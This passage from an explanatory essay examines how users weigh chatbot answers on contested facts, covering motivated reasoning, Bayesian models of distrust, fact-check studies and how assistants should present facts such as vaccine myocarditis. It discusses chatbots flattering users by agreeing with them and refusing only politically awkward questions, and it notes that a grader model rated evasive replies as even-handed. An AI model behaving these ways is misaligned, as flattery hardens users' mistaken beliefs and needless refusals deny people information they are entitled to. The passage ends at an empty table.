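But an average is a poor way to detect the effects of flattery, because an agreeable chatbot pushes people in opposite directions. Suppose half of the participants rate a false statement at 6 out of 7 and the other half rate it at 2. The chatbot agrees with everyone, and the ratings move to 7 and 1. Everyone has become more certain, but the average is still 4. The researchers also measured extremism, but they counted only people who crossed from one side of the scale to the other, and nobody in this example does. The result is therefore reassuring about the public's average knowledge but provides little evidence about whether flattery hardens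 individual opinions.

People can also feel confirmed without returning to their old belief. In Jonas's study, participants felt less angry and more confirmed in their views after talking to ChatGPT. But the video had made them see somewhat more benefit in nuclear power, and that change was still present after the conversation and at a follow-up six weeks later. A researcher who had asked only how they felt would have concluded that ChatGPT had reinforced their scepticism.

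People also don't always want agreement. The Germans tried to prevent it, and Leung and Urminsky's participants rated broad answers as highly as narrow ones. In Biz New Orleans, Leung says that 84% of users would be interested in a "Search Broadly" button. Expressing interest takes no effort, though, and a better test would be whether people press the button after reading an answer they like.

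## Whether resistance is bias or reasonable distrust

A user who reads a correct answer and keeps the old belief may be protecting a conclusion they want, or may have a sensible reason to doubt the chatbot. Both kinds of user give the same rating on a scale from 0 to 100, so researchers cannot tell them apart if they record only how far beliefs move. Proof that the chatbot is reliable could persuade a user who distrusts it, but would do little to persuade one who has already decided what to believe.

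### Motivated numeracy

The best-known evidence of bias comes from Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and three colleagues. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, gave 1,111 American adults a table of results and asked what it showed. For some people the table described a trial of a skin cream, and for others it compared cities that had banned concealed handguns with cities that had not. The numbers were the same in both versions. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* illustrates the gun problem with these figures:

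| Cities | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share where crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| With gun control | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Without gun control | 107 | 21 | 84% |

People who look only at the large number in the corner conclude that gun control increases crime. The right method is to calculate the last column, which participants did not see. It shows that crime rose less often in the cities with gun control. The problem is hard, and 59% of Kahan's participants got it wrong.

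The researchers also gave everyone a nine-question test of numeracy, the ability to reason with numbers. Numerate people did much better than others on the skin cream table, but on the gun table they did much better only when the correct answer suited their politics. In the researchers' statistical model, partisans who would welcome the correct answer were more likely to read the gun table correctly than partisans who would not. The gap was 25 percentage points among people who got three numeracy questions right and 45 points among those who got seven right.

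Kahan and colleagues call this motivated numeracy. On their account, numerate people work through the numbers if they dislike their first impression, but accept it if they like it. They think people do this to protect their standing with friends and neighbours. One citizen's mistake about gun control changes no policy, but someone who voices an opinion their community rejects can lose the trust of people they depend on. The researchers therefore consider such reasoning rational for the individual, even though it prevents the public from agreeing on facts.

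Other teams have mostly failed to repeat the result. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists ten earlier attempts, of which one succeeded, six failed and three gave mixed results. The successful attempt was an Australian study of climate change, *I'll See It When I Believe It* (Nurse and Grant, 2019). One of the failures, *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans when 1,114 of them read tables about masks, lockdowns and vaccines.

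Kahan had argued that the failures came from small or unrepresentative samples, so Stagnaro and colleagues recruited 2,355 people from a panel that one of the original researchers had accepted as representative enough. They used the original numbers and five political topics. Numerate people read the tables more accurately, by the same margin whether or not the answer suited their politics. On gun control, politics made a clear difference only among the less numerate half, which is roughly the opposite of the original finding.

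The simpler part of Kahan's result held up. Participants were 9.3 points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. The gap was still 8.1 points after the researchers adjusted for what people already believed about the topic. Survey answers measure prior beliefs imprecisely, so those beliefs may still explain some of the remaining gap.

*Sorting fact from fiction* (2026) found that people with higher cognitive ability were generally better at judging news, including news that contradicted their views. It also found that ability amplified motivated answers on some topics, and that more complex topics produced more motivated reasoning. Higher ability may therefore make people more biased on difficult subjects, but there is little support for the general claim that intelligent people are the hardest to correct.

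### What prior beliefs and trust can explain

The political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath argued in 2019 that most evidence of motivated reasoning about climate change could be explained equally well by people wanting accurate beliefs but disagreeing about which evidence is credible. A voter who trusts oil-industry scientists and one who trusts the United Nations will draw different conclusions from the same report, even if neither is trying to defend a party.

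Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, found that two standard experimental designs change more than the reader's political motivation. In one, researchers describe identical methods but change the conclusion to suit one side or the other, which also changes how plausible the study is to the reader. An implausible result can make people doubt the method even when they have no emotional stake in it, as when a chemistry teacher checks a thermometer that shows water boiling at 80°C at sea level. In the other design, researchers keep the information the same but change which party endorses it, which also changes how much the reader trusts the endorser.

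Prior beliefs seem to have affected answers in Kahan's own study. People of average politics and numeracy were 26 percentage points more likely to read the gun table correctly when it showed that a ban increased crime than when it showed that a ban reduced crime. Kahan and colleagues had not expected this, and suggest that many people across the political spectrum already thought a ban would not work. If expectations can shift answers that much without party loyalty, they could also explain part of the gap between the parties.

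Defenders of the bias explanation reply that their critics are too generous. Ditto (2019), answering objections to a statistical review of partisan bias, says the team chose the studies that prior beliefs were least able to explain, and that most scientists and laypeople see those studies as demonstrations of bias. The choice of studies is the better argument, because the critics dispute whether the popular impression of bias is correct.

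A harder objection for the critics to answer is that bias can shape people's prior beliefs and trust. A man who trusts only sources that flatter his party may respond logically to each new fact and still be biased, because his wishes determined whom he trusts.

In 2008 the philosopher Thomas Kelly offered a different defence, using the death penalty experiment in which each side found fault with the study it disliked. He argued that searching for flaws is a legitimate way to treat evidence, and that a person who finds a real flaw has learned something. In his view, once the two sides have looked for different flaws, they no longer have the same evidence, so they can reasonably disagree. For example, a man who distrusts vaccines might notice that the FDA's figure for myocarditis covers only the first seven days after a dose. That is a real limitation, and he is right to trust the figure a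 little less.

But the man did not look as hard at the figures for infection. If he had, he would have noticed that extra testing can inflate them. He knows, or could easily know, that he looks for flaws on only one side, so he should expect the other side to have flaws he has not found and make some allowance for them. Kelly's argument excuses people who are unaware of their uneven searching better than it excuses people who have noticed it.

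### How much a denial should change a user's mind

A calculation shows how large the effect of distrust can be. Suppose a user is 80% sure of a claim and a chatbot says it is false. The user thinks the bot is right 90% of the time. The denial could have come about in two ways:

- The claim is true and the bot is wrong: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08
- The claim is false and the bot is right: 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18

The user's new belief is the first figure's share of the total:

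0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18) ≈ 0.31

One answer has taken the user from 80% to 31%.

A second user is also 80% sure of the claim but suspects the company behind the bot. She thinks there is a 70% chance that the bot denies every claim of this kind, true or false, and a 30% chance that it is honest and right 90% of the time. A denial could now have come about in four ways:

| | Bot always denies | Bot is honest |
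|---|---|---|
| Claim is true | 0.8 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.560 | 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.024 |
| Claim is false | 0.2 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.140 | 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.054 |

The four figures add up to 0.778. Her new belief in the claim is the top row's share, and her new suspicion of the bot is the first column's share:

Belief: (0.560 + 0.024) / 0.778 ≈ 0.75

Suspicion: (0.560 + 0.140) / 0.778 ≈ 0.90

Her belief has fallen by only 5 points, and she is now 90% sure that the bot is slanted. She has made no error in her arithmetic and has no preference about the answer, but to an observer she looks like a textbook case of motivated reasoning, because she has dismissed the evidence and attacked its source. Her increased distrust also makes the bot's later answers less persuasive. If she asks about a second, unrelated claim that she also rates at 80%, another denial will lower her belief only to about 79%.

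Now suppose the bot had confirmed the first claim. A bot that always denies could not have done so, which leaves two possibilities:

- The claim is true and the honest bot is right: 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.216
- The claim is false and the honest bot is wrong: 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.006

0.216 / (0.216 + 0.006) ≈ 0.97

Her belief rises to 97%, exactly where the trusting user would have ended up after a confirmation. Her suspicion disappears as well.

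This is why an admission from a distrusted source is worth quoting. An audience that would dismiss the bot's denial should take its confirmation seriously, because the answer appears to go against the bot's bias. A critic of Elon Musk who posts a supporting answer from Grok is relying on this effect. But the calculation assumes that the bot was asked a fair question once and quoted in full. If the user asked repeatedly until it agreed, or cut out its caveats, the admission is much weaker evidence than the 97% figure suggests.

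### When the same answer drives people apart

In that example, a denial lowers everyone's belief at least a little. The psychologists Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp showed in 2014 that two people can also reason correctly from the same evidence and change their beliefs in opposite directions. This rational polarization happens only when they hold different assumptions about something besides the claim itself.

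Suppose a chatbot writes an unusually long denial of a claim, and two users, Ann and Ben, agree on how likely such a denial is in each case. If the company behind the chatbot hides dangerous truths, the chance of a long denial is 80% when the claim is true and 20% when it is false. If the company is honest, the chance is 10% when the claim is true and 70% when it is false, since there is more evidence to present. But Ann is 80% sure that the claim is true and 90% sure that the company hides dangerous truths, while Ben puts these probabilities at 20% and 10%.

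For Ann, the chance of a long denial is 73% if the claim is true and 25% if it is false:

(0.8 × 0.73) / (0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.25) ≈ 0.92

For Ben, the chances are 17% and 65%:

(0.2 × 0.17) / (0.2 × 0.17 + 0.8 × 0.65) ≈ 0.06

Ann has gone from 80% to 92% and Ben from 20% to 6%. The correction has backfired for Ann, even though she handled it without bias.

The main objection to this kind of argument is that a theorist who is free to choose people's assumptions can make nearly any change of belief seem rational. The calculation shows that Ann could be reasoning well, but to show that she is, a researcher would have to find out whether she held those assumptions before she read the answer or adopted them afterwards. True backfire is rare in experiments, so few people seem to treat ordinary corrections the way Ann treats this one.

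### When the distrust itself is unreasonable

The suspicious user's conclusion is only as good as the 70% she started with. Her own reactions provide one check on it. Before she asks, she should expect a denial with probability 78% and a confirmation with probability 22%. Her average belief afterwards must equal her belief beforehand:

0.778 × 0.75 + 0.222 × 0.97 ≈ 0.80

Therefore, if a user's confidence in a belief would rise a lot when the bot confirms it, their confidence must also fall somewhat when the bot denies it. Many people would break this rule by counting a confirmation as strong support and dismissing a denial. This is biased however much they distrust the bot, because asking the question could then only make them more certain.

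A second check is to test the bot on something the user already knows. If she thinks it denies all claims of official wrongdoing, she can ask about MK Ultra, the CIA conspiracy that really happened. Suppose a slanted bot would deny even this 95% of the time, while an honest one would confirm it 90% of the time. If the bot confirms it, her suspicion should fall sharply:

(0.7 × 0.05) / (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 0.11

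If the bot then denies the claim she cares about, her belief should drop to about 47% instead of 75%. The test takes only one message, but it works only if the bot would treat both subjects alike, so the test question should resemble the disputed one. A user who refuses to run such a test, or explains away every result, has less excuse for her distrust than one who has never thought of testing the bot.

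Some suspicion is reasonable. Elbouanani and colleagues found that several language models were more receptive to left-leaning users, which gives a conservative some reason for caution. But a model can be less critical of one side's arguments and still report facts correctly, so this finding does not justify rejecting every unwelcome factual claim. Likewise, Musk's ownership of Grok does not justify a progressive in dismissing all of its answers.

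### How people treat chatbots with a political slant

If people strongly distrusted the other side's chatbot, they should largely ignore it. He, Horne and Nevo tested this in two experiments with 705 American adults, reported in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026). They built two fact-checkers on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. One searched left-leaning outlets such as the *Guardian* and MSNBC and wrote from a liberal viewpoint, and the other searched right-leaning outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart and wrote from a conservative one. Participants saw examples of each bot's sources before using it.

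Each participant rated their trust in eight political headlines from 1 to 5, discussed them with a bot and rated them again. In the first experiment, each of the 412 participants used one bot for four headlines and the other bot for the remaining four. In the second, each of the 293 participants chose one bot to use for all eight.

| Headline and bot's verdict | Change in trust, first experiment | Change in trust, second experiment |
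|---|---|---|
| True headline, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False headline, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True headline, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

The bot's politics made little difference overall and mattered mainly for true headlines that favoured the other side. When the bot confirmed these headlines, participants' trust in them rose less if they thought the bot was also on the other side. The calculation predicts this, because people would expect a partisan bot to confirm its own side's news. By the same calculation, people should also discount an opposing bot's rejection of news that favours their own side. He and colleagues found no such pattern for false headlines, so participants seem to have been less suspicious than a careful reasoner might have been in their position.

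Participants were arguably too trusting. A wrong verdict on a true headline lowered their trust in the headline about as much as a correct verdict raised it. The experiments had no group that simply rated the headlines twice, so repeated rating might have shifted the scores slightly, but it would not explain why the scores followed the bot's mistakes.

The bots were unusual in ways that probably reduced distrust. Both had instructions to cite fact-checking organisations where possible, both reached the correct verdict on most headlines, and neither had an owner whom people loved or hated. Renault and colleagues found a partisan difference when they named Grok as the source of a fact-check, so a bot's public reputation may matter more than the slant of its sources.

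Participants' politics showed more clearly when they could choose which bot to use. In the second experiment, 89% of liberals chose the left-leaning bot and 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. This preference does not prove bias either, because someone who thinks Fox News is accurate would choose a bot that cites it even if they wanted only the truth. The right-leaning bot was slightly less accurate on true headlines, labelling 80–86% of them correctly, compared with 88–91% for the left-leaning bot.

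Wang (2026), in *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, asked American adults to use ordinary ChatGPT to evaluate claims about the climate. Participants' own characteristics affected how credible they found its answers more than differences between the answers did. People found the answers more credible if they already accepted the scientific consensus, followed climate change closely, knew ChatGPT well or were younger. They also gave more credit to replies that were positive in tone and rich in content.

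The correlation between accepting the climate consensus and believing ChatGPT is consistent with both bias and reasonable distrust. Someone who thinks climate scientists are wrong may want to protect that belief, but also has a straightforward reason to think a chatbot that repeats the scientists' views is wrong. A correlation like this cannot distinguish between the two explanations, however large the sample.

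Glauser (2026), in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, notes that researchers know far less about how the public views AI fact-checks than about how it views human ones. No large representative survey appears to have measured trust in AI fact-checks specifically. General surveys of trust in AI are a poor substitute, because a person may fear what AI will do to jobs and still believe an AI fact-check of a headline.

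Research on human fact-checkers suggests that such a survey would overstate how far distrustful people ignore corrections. In a study of more than 14,000 Americans led by Cameron Martel, warning labels cut the sharing of false headlines by about 25%. Among people with little trust in fact-checkers, Glauser reports, labels still cut sharing by more than 16%. In the conspiracy dialogues, people who distrusted AI were also less resistant to correction than their stated distrust implied.

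People also seem to grant trust for sensible reasons. In a later study by Martel and colleagues, both Democrats and Republicans preferred expert fact-checkers to laypeople. But they could trust a jury of laypeople as much as they trusted experts, or more, if the jury was large, had discussed the question and represented both parties equally. Those features make a panel harder for one group to control, so at least part of the public's distrust depends on evidence about the source.

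### Experiments that separate bias from distrust

In *The Fake News Effect*, the economist Michael Thaler (2024) found a way to study bias separately from distrust. He asked about 1,000 Americans factual questions with numerical answers, on subjects such as refugees and violent crime. Each person gave the number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying that the true answer was higher or lower than their number. The message came either from a source that always told the truth or from one that always lied, and they had to judge which.

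An unbiased person learns nothing from this message about whether the source is truthful. The truthful source says "higher" if the answer is higher, the lying source says it if the answer is lower, and the participant has just called those two possibilities equally likely. Prior beliefs therefore cannot explain why a participant trusts one message more than the other, and the source has no reputation that could explain it.

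Participants nevertheless thought that messages suiting their party were 9 percentage points more likely to come from the truthful source. The effect appeared on eight of the nine political topics, was larger among stronger partisans, and appeared again in a new sample a year later. Participants also trusted false messages that reinforced their mistakes more than true messages that corrected them. This is good evidence that political bias exists apart from distrust, although it depends on participants having understood an odd task and reported their best guesses accurately.

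The bias has a small effect compared with the effect distrust can have. If the two ratings were centred on 50%, they would be 54.5% and 45.5%, so a preference multiplies the odds of the welcome answer by about 1.2. A denial from a trusted bot that is right 90% of the time divides a claim's odds by 9. Adding Thaler's bias to the trusting user's calculation would leave her at about 35% instead of 31%, while the second user's distrust left her at 75%. This comparison is rough, and a committed campaigner may be far more biased than Thaler's average participant. But it suggests that a user who hardly moves after a clear denial probably distrusts the bot, even if other things also influence her.

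The situation may matter as much as the person. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, relied on the principle that the order in which people receive information should not affect their conclusions. In their first experiment, people learned which party's politicians supported a proposal either before or after reading reasons for and against it. Party endorsements strongly affected how people said they would vote, but their timing made no difference, so they did not seem to distort how people read the reasons.

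In the second experiment, the researchers gave no party labels and randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposal. Those who learned their side only after reading the information were about 7% more likely to support the proposal if assigned to argue for it than against it. Among those who learned it beforehand, the difference was nearly 12%. Knowing which side they would argue apparently changed how people took in the facts.

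Little and Nunnari conclude that motivated reasoning about politics may be less common than people think, and may arise mainly in argument. Thaler's results suggest that partisanship alone can also produce it. The proposals in the first experiment had supporters and opponents in both parties, so participants may have had less at stake than on refugees or guns. Even so, if argument encourages motivated reasoning, a person who asks a chatbot about a vaccine before an appointment may read the same answer quite differently from a person who calls on Grok during a quarrel.

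Researchers could combine these methods to test a chatbot directly. Merola, in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, notes that scholars now mostly agree that a successful test must change people's motives experimentally, and random assignment to a side does this. The experiment could run as follows:

1. Participants rate a disputed claim and say how often they think the bot would deny such a claim if it were true, and if it were false.
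2. The researchers randomly assign each person a side to argue later. They reveal it to half of the participants now and to the other half after the next step.
3. Everyone reads the same accurate answer from the same bot.
4. Everyone rates the claim and the bot again before the argument begins.

Random assignment would make distrust of the bot about equal in all the groups. If distrust were the whole explanation, the gap between the two sides would be the same whether people learned their side early or late. A larger gap among those who learned it early would show that the wish to win had changed how they read the answer. Researchers could also use each person's rating of the bot from the first step to calculate how much their belief should have changed, and compare that with how much it did change.

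No published study appears to have done this. The design's main weakness would be that being assigned a side for ten minutes is very different from lifelong loyalty, so a small effect would be weak evidence about activists. Letting participants question the bot before the final rating would also be useful. If people who knew their side early asked for objections only to the half of the answer that hurt their case, the transcripts would show the uneven scrutiny that Kelly described.

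## How assistants should present contested facts

A single message does not show whether a user distrusts the chatbot, wants a particular answer or is simply curious, but the chatbot's makers still have to decide how it should answer all of them. They have five main options for contested facts, meaning factual matters on which political or social groups disagree.

| Policy | Reply to "Do COVID-19 vaccines cause myocarditis?" |
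|---|---|
| State the verdict | "Yes, but rarely." |
| Set out several views | "Health agencies consider the vaccines safe for the heart, while critics point to cases of myocarditis." |
| Add context | "Yes, but rarely, and in most groups COVID-19 itself causes it more often." |
| Ask first | "Are you deciding about a dose? How old is the person, and are they male or female?" |
| Decline | "I can't discuss vaccine safety. Please ask a doctor." |

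### What each policy gets right and wrong

A plain verdict suits a question with a known answer, and many people will read only the first line. But a man of 20 considering a second Moderna dose and a woman of 60 considering a first Pfizer dose would both be told "Yes, but rarely." In the English data, his dose was riskier than infection for men under 40, while hers was far less risky than infection for women like her. A campaigner can also reverse the impression the answer gives by deleting "but rarely."

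Presenting several views is right when the evidence is divided. Nordic and American researchers reached opposite conclusions about whether infection or a second Pfizer dose gives young males a higher risk of myocarditis, and an answer that reported only one conclusion would mislead. The evidence is not divided on whether the vaccines can cause myocarditis, since US regulators require the manufacturers to print the risk on the label. Giving "health agencies" and "critics" a sentence each on that question is false balance, which means presenting two sides as equally supported when the evidence favours one. It also wrongly implies that the agencies deny the risk.

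OpenAI (2025) tried to avoid false balance in an earlier version of its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. It told models to give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. These measures can conflict when a popular view has little evidence or when few experts yet accept a well-supported new finding. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a LessWrong post about an early version, includes the complaint that what counts as true seemed to depend on popular opinion. The critic proposed that models explicitly separate factual claims from value judgments instead.

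Adding context gives users the kind of evidence the supplement seller left out, even if they don't ask for it. The main objection is paternalism, or steering people for their own good instead of letting them judge for themselves. If a chatbot follows every fact about vaccine injury with a reminder that the virus is worse, users may suspect that it is managing their opinions.

Developers can check for one-sidedness by reversing the question. A chatbot that mentions infection whenever someone asks about the vaccines' risks should also mention those risks when someone asks how vaccination protects the heart. The order of facts and context matters too. In one of OpenAI's 2025 examples, a user asks for average scores on the SAT, an American college admissions test, by ethnicity and parents' education. In the approved reply, the assistant gives the figures and then notes that family circumstances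 and access to good schooling influence them. OpenAI counted refusing to answer as a violation.

The case for asking first is strong here because the risk varies so much with age, sex and vaccine. But a person who wanted a simple fact may leave when they get a question instead, or suspect the chatbot of tailoring the facts to who they are. The chatbot can avoid both problems by answering in general terms and then offering more specific figures.

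Refusing to answer protects people from a chatbot's mistakes, and a developer might also hope to keep the facts from people who would misuse them. But the campaigner can copy the same figures from the vaccine's label, so a refusal barely slows him down, while the mother deciding about her son's next dose may not know where to look. Refusing makes more sense when the information itself is the means of doing harm, as with detailed instructions for making a weapon, which OpenAI's models had to refuse to give.

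A refusal can also look like a cover-up. Suppose a user thinks there is a 30% chance that the company hides vaccine injuries. She expects its chatbot to refuse her question 90% of the time if the company does hide them, and 20% of the time, out of caution, if it does not. When the chatbot refuses, there are two possibilities:

- The company hides injuries: 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27
- The company is merely cautious: 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14

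0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14) ≈ 0.66

The refusal has raised her suspicion from 30% to 66% and given her no information about the vaccine. If the chatbot refused all medical questions, she would expect a refusal whether or not her suspicion was correct, so she would learn little from it. The refusal seems suspicious because the chatbot refuses only the politically awkward questions.

### What the companies' rules ask for

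OpenAI published a new Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The rules now follow five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

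Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that objectivity is still the default. Users and developers can explicitly ask the model to take a particular perspective, but it should not assume they want one merely because it thinks they would like to hear it. A user who types "Why did regulators hide vaccine heart damage?" has revealed a suspicion but has not asked for a one-sided case. Under this rule, the model should give that user the ordinary evidence, including that regulators require a warning.

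A model that judges what people really want might also start judging what they ought to know. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks "paternalism or worse". The model may raise relevant information or consequences that the user has overlooked, but it should not treat its guess about what the user will eventually choose as a choice already made. On this reading, a chatbot may mention infection to someone who asked only about the vaccine, but it should not leave out the vaccine's risk because it predicts that he would eventually be glad to have had the dose.

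Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI policy, thinks the new Spec is similar to the old one in practice. He complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what the model should do in difficult cases. Vaccine safety raises many such cases because people often mix questions of fact with questions of value.

The 2025 version treated factual and moral questions separately. On factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, OpenAI told the model to rely on good sources and emphasise the best-supported position. On most moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it told the model to describe the relevant laws, norms and perspectives without taking a side. OpenAI made an exception for fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery, which the model was to call wrong. It also warned against false neutrality and excessive qualification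 where no valid opposing view exists.

"Do COVID-19 vaccines cause myocarditis?" is a factual question, and "Should employers require vaccination?" is largely a question of value. "Are the vaccines safe for a 20-year-old man?" is both. The number of cases per million doses is a fact, but "safe" also implies that the number is low enough, and people can reasonably disagree about how low it should be. A chatbot can give him the rates of myocarditis after vaccination and after infection, explain where the studies conflict, and say that how much risk to accept is his decision. If it just answers "yes", it makes that decision for him and presents it as a fact.

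In *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Anthropic wrote that people who ask about politics should get comprehensive, accurate and balanced responses. It calls *Claude's constitution* the final authority on its vision for Claude, but warns that Claude may not always live up to it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI also accepts that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec.

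### Testing for political balance

Anthropic also tests how evenly models treat the two sides of a political dispute. It gives a model pairs of requests on the same contentious topic, written from opposing perspectives. Another model then grades how even-handed the replies are, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether they refuse the request.

Ratings of even-handedness depend partly on the grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the company had OpenAI's GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts that Claude had also graded. The two graders disagreed most about Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic's staff looked into the disagreement and found that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of replies as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but didn't engage with the request. A user who received that reply could reasonably have complained of unequal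 treatment.

Even a perfect grader would measure only whether a model treats two requests alike, and accuracy sometimes requires treating them differently. Suppose one user asks a model to explain why the vaccines are worse for most people's hearts than COVID-19, and another asks it to explain why COVID-19 is worse. Two equally long, confident and well-written essays would score well for balance, but the English figures contradict the first essay's claim. Such tests suit disputes about values, such as those over mandates. For factual disputes, developers also need to check each answer against the evidence.

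In July 2025 President Trump signed an order barring federal agencies from buying AI systems that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas", according to Fortune (2025). The order named diversity, equity and inclusion initiatives as a threat to reliable AI. Few people would defend sacrificing accuracy to ideology, but it is hard to decide when a system has done so. For example, American health officials have contradicted one another about deaths after vaccination, and a chatbot that repeats one official's figures may look ideological to another. A rule requiring truthfulness therefore works only if its enforcers can cite evidence that outsiders can check.

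### The same facts for users of different politics

Many chatbots store information from earlier conversations, so a model may already have access to how someone votes when they ask about vaccines. OpenAI's new Model Spec has a section on how models should use memories and other context to interpret what people want. Mowshowitz summarises the advice as adjusting to the context without reading too much into it.

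Some personal details change the correct answer. A person's risk of myocarditis, for example, depends on their age and sex but not on their voting record. A fairness rule in the 2025 Spec told the model to consider relevant context and ignore irrelevant details. In its example, a proof of Pythagoras's theorem deserves the same mark whether the student is called Mike or Maria.

There is only weak evidence for the best argument for tailoring answers to a user's politics, which is that it might persuade more people of the truth. When Hopkins and colleagues tailored debunking dialogues to Republicans' values, the effect was no larger than without tailoring. A chatbot can respond to an objection a conservative user raises without assuming that all conservatives share it.

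OpenAI's 2025 rules also barred persuasion aimed at the political views of a particular person or group. In one example, a 41-year-old father who plans to vote for Candidate X asks the model to change his mind. The model could give him information relevant to his interests and general arguments for the other candidate, but not arguments tailored to him. OpenAI reasoned that anyone could otherwise get tailored propaganda by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. On factual matters, this restraint may make little difference to how much people's beliefs change. In *Just the Facts*, an AI told only to inform people reduced belief in conspiracy theories about as much as one told to persuade them.

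An assistant can give everyone the same facts while varying the wording and order. A user who distrusts drug companies may want to know that regulators imposed the warning label, and one who fears the virus may want the infection figures first. The risk is that the assistant will also leave out different facts for different users. One way to check is to imagine the two users swapping answers. If either finds a fact in the other's answer that would have changed their own conclusion, the assistant has left out something important. People do compare screenshots, and an omission like that would be fair evidence of bias.

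A single text can also satisfy readers with opposing politics. *Can LLMs Contribute to Cooperative Fact-Checking?* reports a three-month trial on X's Community Notes system. An AI wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts. More than 42,000 users supplied about 108,000 ratings. Raters with different political leanings gave the AI's notes more positive ratings than the human-written notes. X's rules limited how many people saw the AI's notes, but the advantage remained after the researchers accounted for this.

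This is encouraging because real users rated the notes on real disputes. But the trial did not measure belief, and people can call a note helpful without changing their minds. Volunteer raters may also care more about accuracy than the people who shared the misleading post.

### Experiments on detail, tone and form

Wording also affects how far people follow a correct answer. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 Americans each rated 12 factual claims and 12 opinions from 0 to 100, read an AI response to each, and rated it again. The AI was always right about the facts and agreed with the participant's opinions half the time.

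The researchers varied the responses' detail and tone. A detailed response contained at least two facts, two sources and two statistics, while a brief one contained one fact and one source. Hedged responses included phrases such as "I'm not sure", emphatic ones included words such as "undoubtedly", and plain ones included neither. The last column of the table is calculated from the researchers' counts.

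| Tone | Average movement towards the AI's position, in points | Cases where people moved away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 10.6 | 23% |
| Plain | 15.6 | 18% |
| Emphatic | 13.2 | 17% |

A plain tone shifted people's views the most. It also made them more likely to change sides than a hedged tone did, while an emphatic tone had no clear effect on whether they changed sides. Extra detail increased the shift in views by an estimated 3.7 points. The detailed responses contained more facts, sources and statistics, so it is unclear which of these mattered.

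Participants also had to say which side the AI had taken, and they got this wrong 9.8% of the time. Neither tone nor detail clearly affected the error rate. People who misread the AI moved away from its real position in 75% of cases, compared with 13% for everyone else. When Wu and colleagues measured movement against the position people thought the AI had taken, the share moving away fell from 19.3% to 12.2%. More than a third of the apparent backfire was therefore misunderstanding, which experimenters could mistake for resistance if they don't check whether people understood a correction.

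But these participants had little reason to resist. Many of the factual claims were trivia, such as where the 2016 Summer Olympics took place, and participants earned a bonus for accuracy. About 94% said they trusted AI at least moderately. A plain tone may be less effective with someone who distrusts the chatbot or has publicly argued the opposite view.

In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) compared eight forms of advice, including some designed to mislead. Their 98 participants judged 40 claims as true or false and could ask for advice before settling on an answer. They asked for it 77% of the time, and their overall accuracy rose from 56% to 72%.

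The two clearest forms of advice, a direct statement of the key evidence and an explanation that reasoned from it step by step, did best. The paper is inconsistent about which of them helped more. Advice that asked probing questions, such as "How are Nike and ASICS connected?", did not improve accuracy, took people about 18 seconds longer than the direct statement, and was disliked by participants. This counts against answering a factual question with one that tests the person's reasoning, but not against asking for a detail needed to find the right figure, such as their age.

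People were also poor judges of which advice helped them. They most liked advice that surrounded the relevant fact with distracting details, though it did not reliably improve their accuracy. Their confidence rose after every kind of advice, even the kinds that did not help. A company that chose answers by user ratings could therefore end up with ones that people enjoy but learn little from.

The differences between the eight forms are only suggestive. The researchers used five claims for each form and never paired any claim with more than one form, so some of the differences may come from the claims. They also told participants after each claim whether they had been right. This may explain why even some of the misleading advice seemed to raise accuracy, since people could learn which advisers not to trust.

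### A myocarditis answer that survives quotation

The sample answer at the start of this account is accurate as a whole but easy to take apart. The word "rare" came only in its second sentence, so the campaigner could post the first one unaltered and leave it out. A better version might read:

> The Pfizer and Moderna COVID-19 vaccines can, in rare cases, cause inflammation of the heart muscle (myocarditis) or its lining (pericarditis). US regulators estimate about 8 cases per million doses in people under 65, and about 27 per million in males aged 12 to 24, the group at highest risk. In English data up to December 2021, COVID-19 caused more myocarditis than the vaccines in most groups, but in men under 40, a second Moderna dose caused more than the virus did (97 extra cases per million after the dose, against 16 after infection). Studies disagree about whether COVID-19 or a second Pfizer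 dose is more likely to cause myocarditis in young men. Most people who develop myocarditis after a vaccine recover, though some still show signs of heart injury on scans months later, and doctors do not yet know what those signs mean. If you are deciding about a dose, I can give the closest figures if you share the person's age and sex and which vaccine is on offer.

| Change | Purpose | Support |
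|---|---|---|
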